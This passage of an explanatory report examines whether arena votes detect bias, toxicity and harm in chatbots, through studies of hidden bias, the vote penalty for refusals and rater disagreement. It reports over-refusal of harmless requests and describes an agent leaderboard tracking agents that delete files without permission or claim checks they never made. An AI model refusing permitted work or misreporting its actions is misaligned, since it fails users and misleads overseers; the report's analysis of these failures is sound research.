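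In a random sample of English chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all the models. The rates were higher for some tasks, especially open-ended ones. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2%, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. An arena that combines all kinds of prompts would dilute even the higher figure. The quality of the answers, including their accuracy, did not differ significantly between genders or racial groups.

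To check the automated judge, Eloundou and colleagues asked crowdworkers to assess a sample of pairs from public chats, with 50 pairs for gender. For each comparison between racial groups, they recruited equal numbers of raters from both groups. The table shows the correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human rating, and how often the two leaned in the same direction.

| What they judged | Correlation | Same direction |
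|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Stereotypes, Asian and white users | 0.75 | 68% |
| Stereotypes, Black and white users | 0.67 | 74% |
| Stereotypes, Hispanic and white users | 0.34 | 42% |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| Which answer uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76% |

The result for gender shows that people can recognise a stereotype when they see both answers and are asked about it. Arena's voters don't see the second answer and aren't asked about stereotypes. The figures for race give less reason to trust the judge, particularly for Hispanic users. A large Llama model agreed with people much better on those pairs, with a correlation of 0.69, so the choice of judge can affect how much racial bias a test finds.

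Some differences are too slight for people to see even side by side. Across 100,000 messages, GPT-4o rated the answer given to the woman's name as simpler in language 52.1% of the time, counting ties as half. But when a user asked for help with the sentence "I are to finish this", GPT-4o rated one of two answers simpler with complete certainty, while human raters were split and slightly favored the other. The researchers treat these finer comparisons as a proof of concept.

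OpenAI was testing its own models and used another of its models as the judge. Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because the messages are private. The study covered only English, two genders and four racial groups. Changing a name also can't show how a chatbot responds to the way someone writes.

### Prejudice without offensive words

A model can infer something about users from their language. Eloundou and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users whose profiles described them as less proficient in English or less educated. These users would see only their own answers, so they might have no reason to think others were getting better ones.

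*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) tested how models react to African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. The researchers gave models texts in this dialect and texts with the same meaning in standard American English, without mentioning race, then asked about the writer's character, likely job and, in hypothetical trials, guilt. The models associated the dialect with worse traits and less prestigious jobs, and convicted its speakers more often.

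Training on human feedback had made the same models describe Black people more favourably when asked about them openly, but it had not reduced the covert prejudice against the dialect. This is what one would expect if raters mark down only the bias they can see. An answer that calls a group lazy is plainly offensive, but one that recommends a cleaning job to someone who wrote in dialect looks harmless.

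Eloundou and colleagues offer some evidence that training can reduce hidden bias too. They compared four models before and after the final stage of training, which includes reinforcement learning. Gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less frequent after this stage, even though most of them would not have been visible in any single answer. The stage may have included more than feedback from raters, so the result doesn't show that raters' preferences caused the reduction.

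The two studies also measured responses to different clues, names and dialect. A name is an obvious clue that a model can learn to ignore, while dialect runs through the whole message. Hofmann and colleagues tested models no later than GPT-4, so their results don't establish how today's chatbots respond to dialect.

### Do people notice a pattern in front of them?

Showing voters more examples might not be enough for them to notice bias. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments, with a total of 769 people, by researchers at Penn State and Oregon State University. They tested whether lay people notice racial imbalance in an AI system's training data. Participants saw photographs that had supposedly been used to train a system to recognise emotions from faces.

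In the first experiment, most of the happy faces were white and most of the sad ones were Black. The second included sets with only white faces. The third used these arrangements, their opposites (such as happy Black faces and sad white ones), and a balanced set, and recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. In each experiment, the researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, and most participants noticed no bias.

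People became suspicious mainly when they saw the system make mistakes, such as misreading Black people's expressions while reading white people's correctly. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* concludes that the make-up of the training data is not an effective cue to bias. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white ones to notice the imbalance in the training data, often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

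These participants looked at photographs, not chatbot answers, and an unbalanced set of faces doesn't by itself harm anyone. They also had advantages over Arena's voters, because they saw many examples together and answered a direct question about fairness. Their response to the system's mistakes suggests that voters might vote against unequal treatment if they could see it plainly in an arena.

### The people affected may not have a vote

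If the people an answer is biased against are the most likely to notice the bias, votes can miss it when those people aren't the ones voting. Many answers on Arena concern someone other than the voter. For example, a manager might ask a chatbot to summarise 20 job applications, then vote for the more useful summary. If the chatbot describes an applicant's career breaks as a lack of commitment, the applicant never sees it, and the manager might not notice the slant or might agree with it.

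Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a user called Lakisha who asks for help with a reference letter for Emily. The answer affects Emily and her prospective employer as well as Lakisha, but the study covers only Lakisha's side. Similarly, in the personal quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, the other person could not rate the chatbot's advice.

The interests of voters and victims can also conflict directly. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a fraudulent message will probably prefer the model that writes the more convincing one, and the person who receives the message doesn't get to vote.

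### What a refusal costs

A model can avoid giving some harmful answers by refusing, but it loses votes when it does. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured this in 49,938 Chatbot Arena contests that ended after one exchange. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which correctly classified 88% of answers not used in training. It distinguished refusals on ethical grounds from technical ones, such as having no access to live prices, and both from answers that stated a reservation but still tried to help.

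The last column of the table shows how often each type won when the other model gave an ordinary answer.

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Ethical reservation, but helps | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical reservation, but helps | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

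Models that refuse more often may also be worse in other ways, so Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and the length of their answers, among other things. Ethical refusals were still associated with a win rate about 37 percentage points lower and a loss rate 32 points higher.

By these figures, votes give developers little incentive to make a model cautious. If a tie counts as half a win, a model that would normally score 50% scores only about 15% when it refuses. If it answers instead, with a 10% chance of writing something toxic, it still scores 45%, even if toxic answers always lose. A developer who cared only about votes would have the model answer unless the chance of a toxic answer exceeded about 70%.

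Pasch's data can't fully separate dislike of refusals from the effect of the prompts that provoke them. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer by using the randomness of chatbots' answers. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes fulfils a nearly identical one, so Kireyev could compare what users did next. Chat logs covering 15 models yielded 13 precise estimates, each for one model in one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

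Leaving a conversation differs from voting against an answer, since a user may leave because they have accepted the refusal. The results still suggest that people's dislike of refusals is partly a reaction to the refusal itself. They also show that the reaction depends on the model and its users, so Pasch's figures may not hold for every chatbot.

Replacing voters with LLM judges would change which responses are rewarded. Pasch's *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025) reports that LLM judges rate ethical refusals, but not technical ones, significantly more favourably than people do. An LLM judge that rewards caution could also reward a model for refusing harmless requests.

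### Are voters right to punish refusals?

Many refusals are excessive, and a model that refuses a reasonable request fails the user. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for categories such as hate, violence and illegal activity, did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals in Pasch's data. These included requests for light-hearted jokes and help cheating in video games. Kireyev points out that researchers who evaluate models treat excessive refusal as a harm in its own right.

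Voters were also somewhat more accepting of ethical refusals when the tool had flagged the prompt. These refusals won 11% of contests, compared with 7% when the prompt had not been flagged. They won 17% for prompts flagged as hateful, though there were only 41 of these. Longer refusals also did better, perhaps because they gave reasons or offered an alternative. A refusal one standard deviation longer than average won about 9 percentage points more often. Many of the refusals in this data were short and formulaic, and voters might be kinder to more considerate ones.

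But excessive refusals explain only part of the penalty. Even when the tool had flagged the prompt, refusals lost 43% of the time, about four times as often as they won. An unflagged prompt may also be harmful, since a request for a joke may be a request to mock a group of people. Pasch acknowledges that the tool can miss subtler cases.

People's views on whether a refusal is appropriate also seem to depend little on why the user is asking. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants judged how ethically appropriate a chatbot's responses were. The type of response, such as a flat refusal or full compliance, accounted for about 22% of the variation in their judgments, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. People were much less negative about responses that gave general information but left out details someone could act on, which suggests that a model can sometimes be cautious without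 losing their approval.

Voters are right to penalize many individual refusals, but a model's score doesn't separate these from the refusals that prevented harm. A developer who wants to reduce needless refusals could count only votes on requests that independent reviewers had judged harmless. Votes on dangerous requests would mostly reflect how much the requesters wanted an answer.

### Testing for harm directly

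Separate tests can avoid several of these problems because researchers choose the prompts and decide what to count. To find rare toxicity, they can provoke it with difficult prompts and run a classifier over thousands of answers. To find unequal treatment, they can change one detail about a person and compare the answers.

Some bias tests also have a ground truth. Eloundou and colleagues quote a question from BBQ, a 2022 benchmark, in which an Asian man had recently been caught with heroin and a Black man was there as his drug counsellor. The model is asked which of them uses drugs. A model that picks the Black man has followed a stereotype instead of the text, and evaluators can mark the answer wrong without asking voters whether they liked it.

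Such questions are unlike most of what people ask a chatbot, and good results on one test may not carry over to another. Eloundou and colleagues list studies with different findings. In one, models making yes-or-no decisions about people gave women about 34% higher odds of a favourable decision. In another, GPT-4 showed stereotyped associations, but these had little effect on how it evaluated cover letters. A developer that publishes a single bias score has therefore tested one kind of bias in one kind of task.

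Refusals can distort bias tests as well as votes. Eloundou and colleagues note that a chatbot that never answers has no name bias. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examines this weakness in tests that score the content of answers. Among models' responses to prompts involving different nationalities, it confirmed 154 refusals, all from Llama 3.1. If a model assessed French applicants normally but refused to assess North Korean ones, a test that scored only the remaining answers could miss the difference. Software can also misidentify refusals. In one of the two sets of responses, 4 of the 67 it flagged were substantive answers that contained a typical refusal phrase.

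People from different groups disagree about what is toxic, so a toxicity classifier has to follow somebody's standard. It would also miss the receptionist suggestion in the earlier example, because that suggestion contains nothing rude.

On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which it says ranks models by how reliably they behave as agents, carrying out tasks for a user rather than just answering questions. The index does not measure bias or toxicity, though its name might suggest that it does. The failures it covers include unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion". Arena's examples of serious failures are deleting files without permission and claiming to have made checks that never took place. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used agents for real tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest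 scorers, and newer generations of models generally did better.

Arena added a safety leaderboard for agents on 3 December, which likewise relies on direct tests instead of votes. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, Arena selected 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to 15 models with downloadable weights, in an environment cut off from the internet, and had other models judge whether the 15 had helped.

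On average, the models complied in about 15% of the runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Arena also found that models carried out an average of 28.8% of the requests at least once in five attempts, so a voter who sees one refusal may overestimate the model's safety. Models complied more often with requests involving fraud (18.9%) than with those involving cyberattacks (11.6%).

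The safety leaderboard accounts for victims who are absent from the vote, because it gives a model no credit for pleasing a fraudster. But it is a preview, and Arena had not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in this way. Like the Alignment Index, it does not test for social bias or toxicity, so a model could do well on both leaderboards and still suggest lower-paid jobs to women.

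## How much do raters disagree about harm, and why?

Raters often disagree about whether a text is toxic, biased or unsafe, even when they are careful and well informed. Carelessness and vague instructions cause some of the disagreement. Much of the rest comes from raters' beliefs and values, which vary widely even among people of the same race, age or country.

Arena votes don't show how much raters disagree about harm because usually only one person votes on each pair of answers. The evidence comes from studies in which several people rated the same texts.

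### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of texts on which two raters give the same judgment, but it can be misleading when toxic texts are rare. Suppose two raters judge 100 chatbot answers. Each marks 5 as toxic, but only 1 answer is marked by both. They agree on that answer and on the 91 that neither marked, so their agreement is 92%. Yet they agree on only 1 of the 9 answers that at least one of them found toxic.

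A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If both raters picked their 5 answers at random, they would both mark a given answer 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass over it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). They would therefore agree by chance 90.5% of the time, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.16.

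Now suppose each rater marks 50 answers as toxic, and 46 of those answers are the same. Raw agreement is again 92%, but chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.84.

Real ratings show the same effect on a smaller scale. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers whether a tweet could offend anyone and whether it offended them personally. Pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on the first question and 74% on the second, but the kappas were 0.48 and 0.30. These figures imply chance agreement of about 54% and 63%. Fewer tweets offended the workers personally, so more of their "no" answers matched by chance.

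Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement among more than two raters. On both, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Both scores depend on which texts the raters see. Researchers who study disagreement often choose borderline texts, so their results overstate how much people would disagree about ordinary ones.

### Seventeen thousand raters

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, recruited 17,280 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Each person rated 20 comments from a pool of 107,620 posted on Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic".

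All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments, and they almost never did so when the median rating was above "not at all toxic". Comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic" made up 53% of the total, and raters were unanimous on 28% of them, which is about 15% of all comments.

Exact agreement is a strict test, since "slightly toxic" and "moderately toxic" count as different ratings. But on 7.5% of the comments, ratings varied about as much as if two of five raters had found the comment harmless and the other three had called it moderately, very and extremely toxic, respectively.

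Raters also disagreed about why a comment was toxic. They could label a toxic comment as an insult, profanity, an identity attack, a threat or sexual harassment, or choose several labels. Agreement on these labels within the typical group of five was low, with a kappa of 0.10. Even when all five found a comment toxic, they chose identical labels only 0.4% of the time.

The researchers had deliberately included many borderline comments. In a pilot study, raters agreed 90% of the time on the comments that an automated toxicity detector scored lowest, but only about 65% of the time on some of those with middling scores. The final collection contained more comments with middling scores.

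Raters may disagree partly because they define "toxic" differently. When the researchers asked people in another pilot what they look for in a toxic comment, about 60% mentioned insulting or demeaning language, a third mentioned attacks on identity or hate speech, and 19% mentioned profanity. Someone who counts swearing as toxic can disagree with someone who doesn't, even if they read the comment the same way.

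People who agree that a comment is toxic may still disagree about whether to remove it. Thirty per cent of the participants would not have removed any of the comments they saw, and about a tenth of this group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

The table shows how some rater characteristics affected the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic, with the other characteristics held constant.

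| Rater | Compared with | Difference in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Considers religion very important | Considers it not important | +84% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | +64% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | +48% |
| Parent | Not a parent | +33% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | +24% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | +13% |
| Has seen toxic content aimed at others | Has not | −22% |

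If a rater who isn't LGBTQ+ had a 20% chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater would have a 29% chance. Men and women did not differ significantly. The analysis measures only how often raters object, so the two largest differences may involve different comments.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been targets of abuse may empathise with other victims, while those who often see abuse may become used to it. The survey can't confirm either explanation. Participants also reported these experiences after the rating task, so the task may have influenced their answers.

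### When raters know the dialect

Raters may also misjudge a text because they don't know how its writer uses language. In 2019, a widely used toxicity detector called Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English and doesn't sound rude to people who speak the dialect.

Sap, Card and colleagues traced this kind of bias to the human ratings used to train such detectors. In two large collections of tweets, crowdworkers more often labelled tweets with features of African American English "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). A detector trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. Another study from 2019 found a similar bias in detectors trained on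 each of five collections, according to the 2026 review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*.

These correlations don't prove that raters were wrong, since tweets in the two dialects might differ in content. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. One group of crowdworkers saw only the tweets, a second also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the writer's likely race. Five workers in each group judged each tweet. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

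| What raters knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Writer's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced how often workers thought a tweet could offend someone, but only information about race significantly reduced how often they found a tweet offensive themselves.

Some of the original ratings therefore depended on what raters didn't know about the writer. But the researchers acknowledge that part of the change may have come from workers not wanting to seem prejudiced. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and the experiment did not compare their ratings with those of people who speak the dialect.

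### Raters' beliefs

Two people with the same information may still disagree because they hold different beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts and then answer questions about their own attitudes. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swear words.

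The table shows how these attitudes correlated with how racist people found the prejudiced posts.

| Rater's attitude | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Denies racial inequality or resents minorities | −0.57 |
| Believes hate speech harms its targets | +0.53 |
| Believes offensive speech should be free from restrictions | −0.47 |
| Is politically conservative | −0.44 |
| Cares about others' well-being | +0.44 |

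These are strong relationships for survey data. A correlation of −0.57 means the first attitude, which the researchers call "racist beliefs", accounts for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. Participants' race mattered less. Black participants rated the prejudiced posts only slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

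The attitude questions and the ratings partly measure the same opinion. One of the posts asked "Where is white history month?", which someone who thinks racial inequality no longer exists may consider a fair question. The correlation between attitudes and ratings is still good evidence that such a rating expresses a belief and isn't just a careless mistake.

The results for African American English were much weaker. People with more racist beliefs rated these posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservative raters found posts in the dialect more offensive and more racist. Disapproval of swearing correlated with traditional values (0.25) and conservative politics (0.17).

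### Conversations with chatbots

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot safety dataset for which researchers at Google and two universities collected an unusually large number of ratings per conversation. It includes 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. All 123 raters of these conversations lived in the United States, and each judged every conversation for harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of company policy.

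The researchers discarded the work of 19 raters, some because they worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The other 104 produced 36,400 overall verdicts, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for this dataset, apparently with the discarded raters included, and 0.27 for the ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected. Raters in another dataset agreed more about whether a text was polite, with an alpha of 0.44.

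Groups also differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, while white raters agreed most when the researchers counted how many people chose the most popular verdict. These groups were small, with 22 Latino and 25 white raters.

A company safety expert had also judged each conversation, and five colleagues had checked the verdict. The majority of the crowd disagreed with the expert on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%.

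Random mistakes can't easily explain such a lopsided result, because they mostly cancel out in the majority view of 104 people. The crowd must have missed dangers that the experts recognised, or applied a more lenient standard. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been enforcing rules that ordinary users don't share.

How much raters agree also depends on the question they are asked. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people rated AI-generated images for harm to themselves and, separately, for harm to others, and they agreed more about harm to others. Women gave higher average scores than men on both questions, and the gap between the two scores was larger for white raters than for other raters. One explanation the paper offers is that women and non-white raters were more sensitive to harmful images because those images more often depicted people like them. If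 raters are asked only whether an image is "harmful", each has to decide whose harm to consider.

### Raters in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison beyond the United States in *D3CODE*. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate 4,554 English-language comments for offensiveness. At least three people from each region rated each comment. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a check involving plainly inoffensive comments.

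Most of the disagreement about harm was between individuals, wherever they lived. Chance-corrected agreement was low, ranging from 0.09 to 0.14 between people from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people from different regions. In six of the eight regions, people agreed with one another significantly more than with outsiders, but the difference was small. Agreement among Western Europeans was 0.14, compared with 0.11 between Western Europeans and people from elsewhere.

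Davani and colleagues also sorted people into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values, such as loyalty, equality and respect for authority. Agreement within these groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. Members of the group with the lowest agreement, who endorsed the fewest moral statements, agreed with one another less than with outsiders. People whose moral values look similar on a questionnaire may therefore still disagree about what is offensive.

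Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation. One comment complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. The majority of raters found it offensive in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries, but not in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, or the regions around India and China. With as few as three raters per region, a single example is weak evidence of what most people in a region think. The overall pattern is more reliable because it covers thousands of comments.

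The study probably overstates everyday disagreement, because half the comments were ones that earlier raters had disagreed about. It may also understate cultural differences, because all the raters had to read English well and the comments came from English-language websites.

### Political slant

Political bias is easier to see in a single answer than unequal treatment of different users is. It also has no answer key, because political questions often depend on values. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants compared answers without knowing which models had written them and made 180,126 judgments, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

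Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, but Republicans thought it was stronger than Democrats did.

One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba supported abolition on grounds of fairness and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Participants judged it left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave arguments for both sides.

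*AI's Political Architecture*, an article by Hall for Free Systems, reports that in a later round, with models released by late summer 2025, Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of five major models. Republicans again saw more slant than Democrats did. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks for quality to answers they judged free of slant. People might call an answer balanced because they like it, but when the first study instructed models to be neutral, participants found the answers both less biased and better.

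These findings suggest that raters don't always reward agreement, even though many prefer a chatbot that takes their side in a personal quarrel. They also show that people with opposing politics can agree about the direction of a bias when a researcher asks them. But the published results are averages over large groups, so two individuals may still often disagree about a particular answer. Hall acknowledges that people may see a correct answer as biased, so a perceived slant doesn't prove that an answer is inaccurate.

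### Careless votes and honest disagreement

Researchers could reduce disagreement by removing careless raters if carelessness were its main cause. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) tested how much careless voting could distort a ranking. They replaced some of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models with random votes and tracked the ranks of three models. When they replaced 10% of the votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st.

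Random votes don't favour any particular model, but they narrow the gaps between scores and add noise, which can reorder models that are already close. With 55,000 votes, each model had been in only about 1,700 contests on average, and the three that the researchers examined were not among the most common. More votes would reduce this kind of error. The 10% is an assumption, because nobody knows what proportion of real votes are careless.

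To look for disagreement among people who were trying hard, Zhao and colleagues then recruited four computer science students with a keen interest in language models and gave them unlimited time. The students compared answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on five criteria, including reasoning and writing style. Across four pairs of models, the highest of the 20 kappas was about 0.27, and five were below zero, meaning the students agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

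The questions were about quality, not harm, and four students are a small group. But the result shows why a website can't safely identify careless voters by looking for people who disagree with others, as Arena's founders tried to do. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models instead, because people tend to agree more about which model is better overall than about individual answers. They also argue that honest disagreement is informative, since split votes may show that two models are about equally good.

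Experts disagree about harm too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists could not reach a reliable consensus on whether chatbots' answers about mental health were therapeutically appropriate. The study attributes the disagreement to differences in their professional frameworks and values. A lack of relevant knowledge is unlikely to explain it.

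Language models used as raters also disagree with each other, though they don't get bored or take offence. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the examples in a safety dataset, even when both came from the same family. One likely reason is that "safe" is too vague a category for borderline cases. More precise instructions might reduce this disagreement, but raters would then be applying the instruction writer's standard.

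*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines why people disagree when choosing between two chatbot answers. The researchers read 100 disagreements from each of two datasets and sorted them by cause. Some requests, such as those for creative writing, were matters of taste, and others could be read in more than one way. People also differed over how long an answer should be and how to organise it. Raters prefer longer answers on average, but many individual raters don't.

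Refusals were another common source of disagreement. Some raters preferred an answer that declined a request for safety reasons, while others preferred one that complied. Raters also disagreed when both answers were refusals, for example over whether a flat "no" was better than one with an explanation or an alternative. These choices reflect different ideas of how a chatbot should behave, so treating the minority's votes as errors would assume that the majority was right.

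Researchers often can't tell whether a disagreement comes from sincere differences, mistakes or poorly designed questions, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate these. One test would be to have the same people rate the same texts again some weeks later. Someone who reverses their verdict without a reason was probably guessing, while someone who repeats it more likely holds a stable opinion. A stable opinion can still rest on a misunderstanding, as the experiment with dialect shows, so researchers would also have to test whether more information changes it.

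### How much does a rater's group explain?

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues argued against using differences between groups to predict a rater's opinion from their race, age or gender. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each of its members.

Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another find a comment toxic. A large survey would easily detect the difference. But someone who guessed an individual's opinion from their group would be right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

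In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained language models to predict how individuals would rate texts. Adding the raters' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, but training on each person's earlier ratings improved them by a relatively large margin. The researchers caution that they tested only these four characteristics, and that others might be more informative.

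Kumar and colleagues had found something similar when they adjusted the Perspective detector's threshold for calling a comment toxic. Setting the threshold separately for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while setting it for each person improved it by 86%. Each participant had rated only 20 comments, so some of the larger gain may come from fitting the threshold to so few ratings.

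A characteristic that predicts individuals' ratings poorly can still affect a group's decision. If 101 people from the first group in the example voted on the comment, the majority would call it toxic about 84% of the time, compared with about 16% for 101 people from the second group. The result can therefore depend on whom the researchers recruit, even when the groups differ only slightly in opinion.

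*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) shows this effect in ratings of AI-generated images. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else, then averaged each set into a verdict of safe or unsafe. South Asian, Latino and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 images in the "bias" category that other groups judged safe. Age made little difference to verdicts on violent or sexually explicit images.

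Recruiting people with varied moral values might capture more of the disagreement than recruiting by demographic group. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that values and individual rating habits predict safety judgments better than demographics do. But measuring these for every rater is expensive, so demographic groups remain a useful but rough substitute.

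## What is lost when disagreeing raters are averaged?

Averaging raters' judgments hides how strongly people feel and which people object. A model can rank first while a large minority finds it offensive, and a remark can be labeled "not toxic" even though everyone it insulted called it toxic.

Suppose 60% of voters mildly prefer model A to model B because its answers are livelier, while the other 40% prefer B because they find A demeaning. A wins 60% of the votes and leads by about 70 points on Arena's scale. It would have the same lead if the 40% only mildly preferred B, because votes don't record how strong a preference is.

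Marks out of ten would distinguish the two cases. If the majority gave A a 7, the offended minority gave it a 1, and everyone gave B a 6, A would average 4.6 and B would average 6. But people use scales differently, and anyone who wants to sway the result can exaggerate.

Majority labels have a similar weakness. Suppose ten raters judge a remark about an ethnic group, and only the two who belong to that group mark it as toxic. The majority label is "not toxic". With 1,000 raters in the same proportions, 200 would object and the label would stay the same. If the group made up 2% of available raters, a random panel of ten would include none of its members 82% of the time.

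### What a single score adds up

Reward models and arena rankings both rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which treats disagreement as random variation around one shared set of values. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when raters want different things, the model's scores rank the options in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count, given unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs. An option's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other options.

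The Borda winner can be an option that most people would reject in a direct comparison. Suppose an arena has three models. Joker answers with crude jokes, Plain gives the same answers without the jokes, and Refuser declines to answer. Sixty percent of voters rank Joker first, Plain second and Refuser third. The other 40% find the jokes so offensive that they rank Plain first, Refuser second and Joker third. The table shows each model's share of the votes and its Bradley-Terry score, with Joker's set at 1,000.

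| Model | Against Joker | Against Plain | Against Refuser | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 1,053 |
| Joker | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1,000 |
| Refuser | 40% | 0% | | 20% | 784 |

Plain comes first, although 60% of voters would choose Joker over it. Joker also beats the third option in a direct vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting theory in machine learning, notes that the Borda count can fail to pick an option that beats every other in direct votes.

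Many people would welcome this result because Plain is nobody's last choice, but the offended minority gets it only because Refuser is in the arena. Without Refuser, Joker leads Plain by 70 points. Joker would also be first if a slightly weaker copy of Joker replaced Refuser. How much protection a minority gets therefore depends on which other models are in the arena.

Siththaranjan and colleagues add that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the example, the 60% could put Joker back in first place by pretending to prefer Refuser to Plain. In a blind arena, they would have to recognise the models by their style, which is not hard if one always refuses.

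The researchers give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Training the chatbot on their votes makes it mention the grant less, which slightly improves its advice for most users but badly harms those who need the money.

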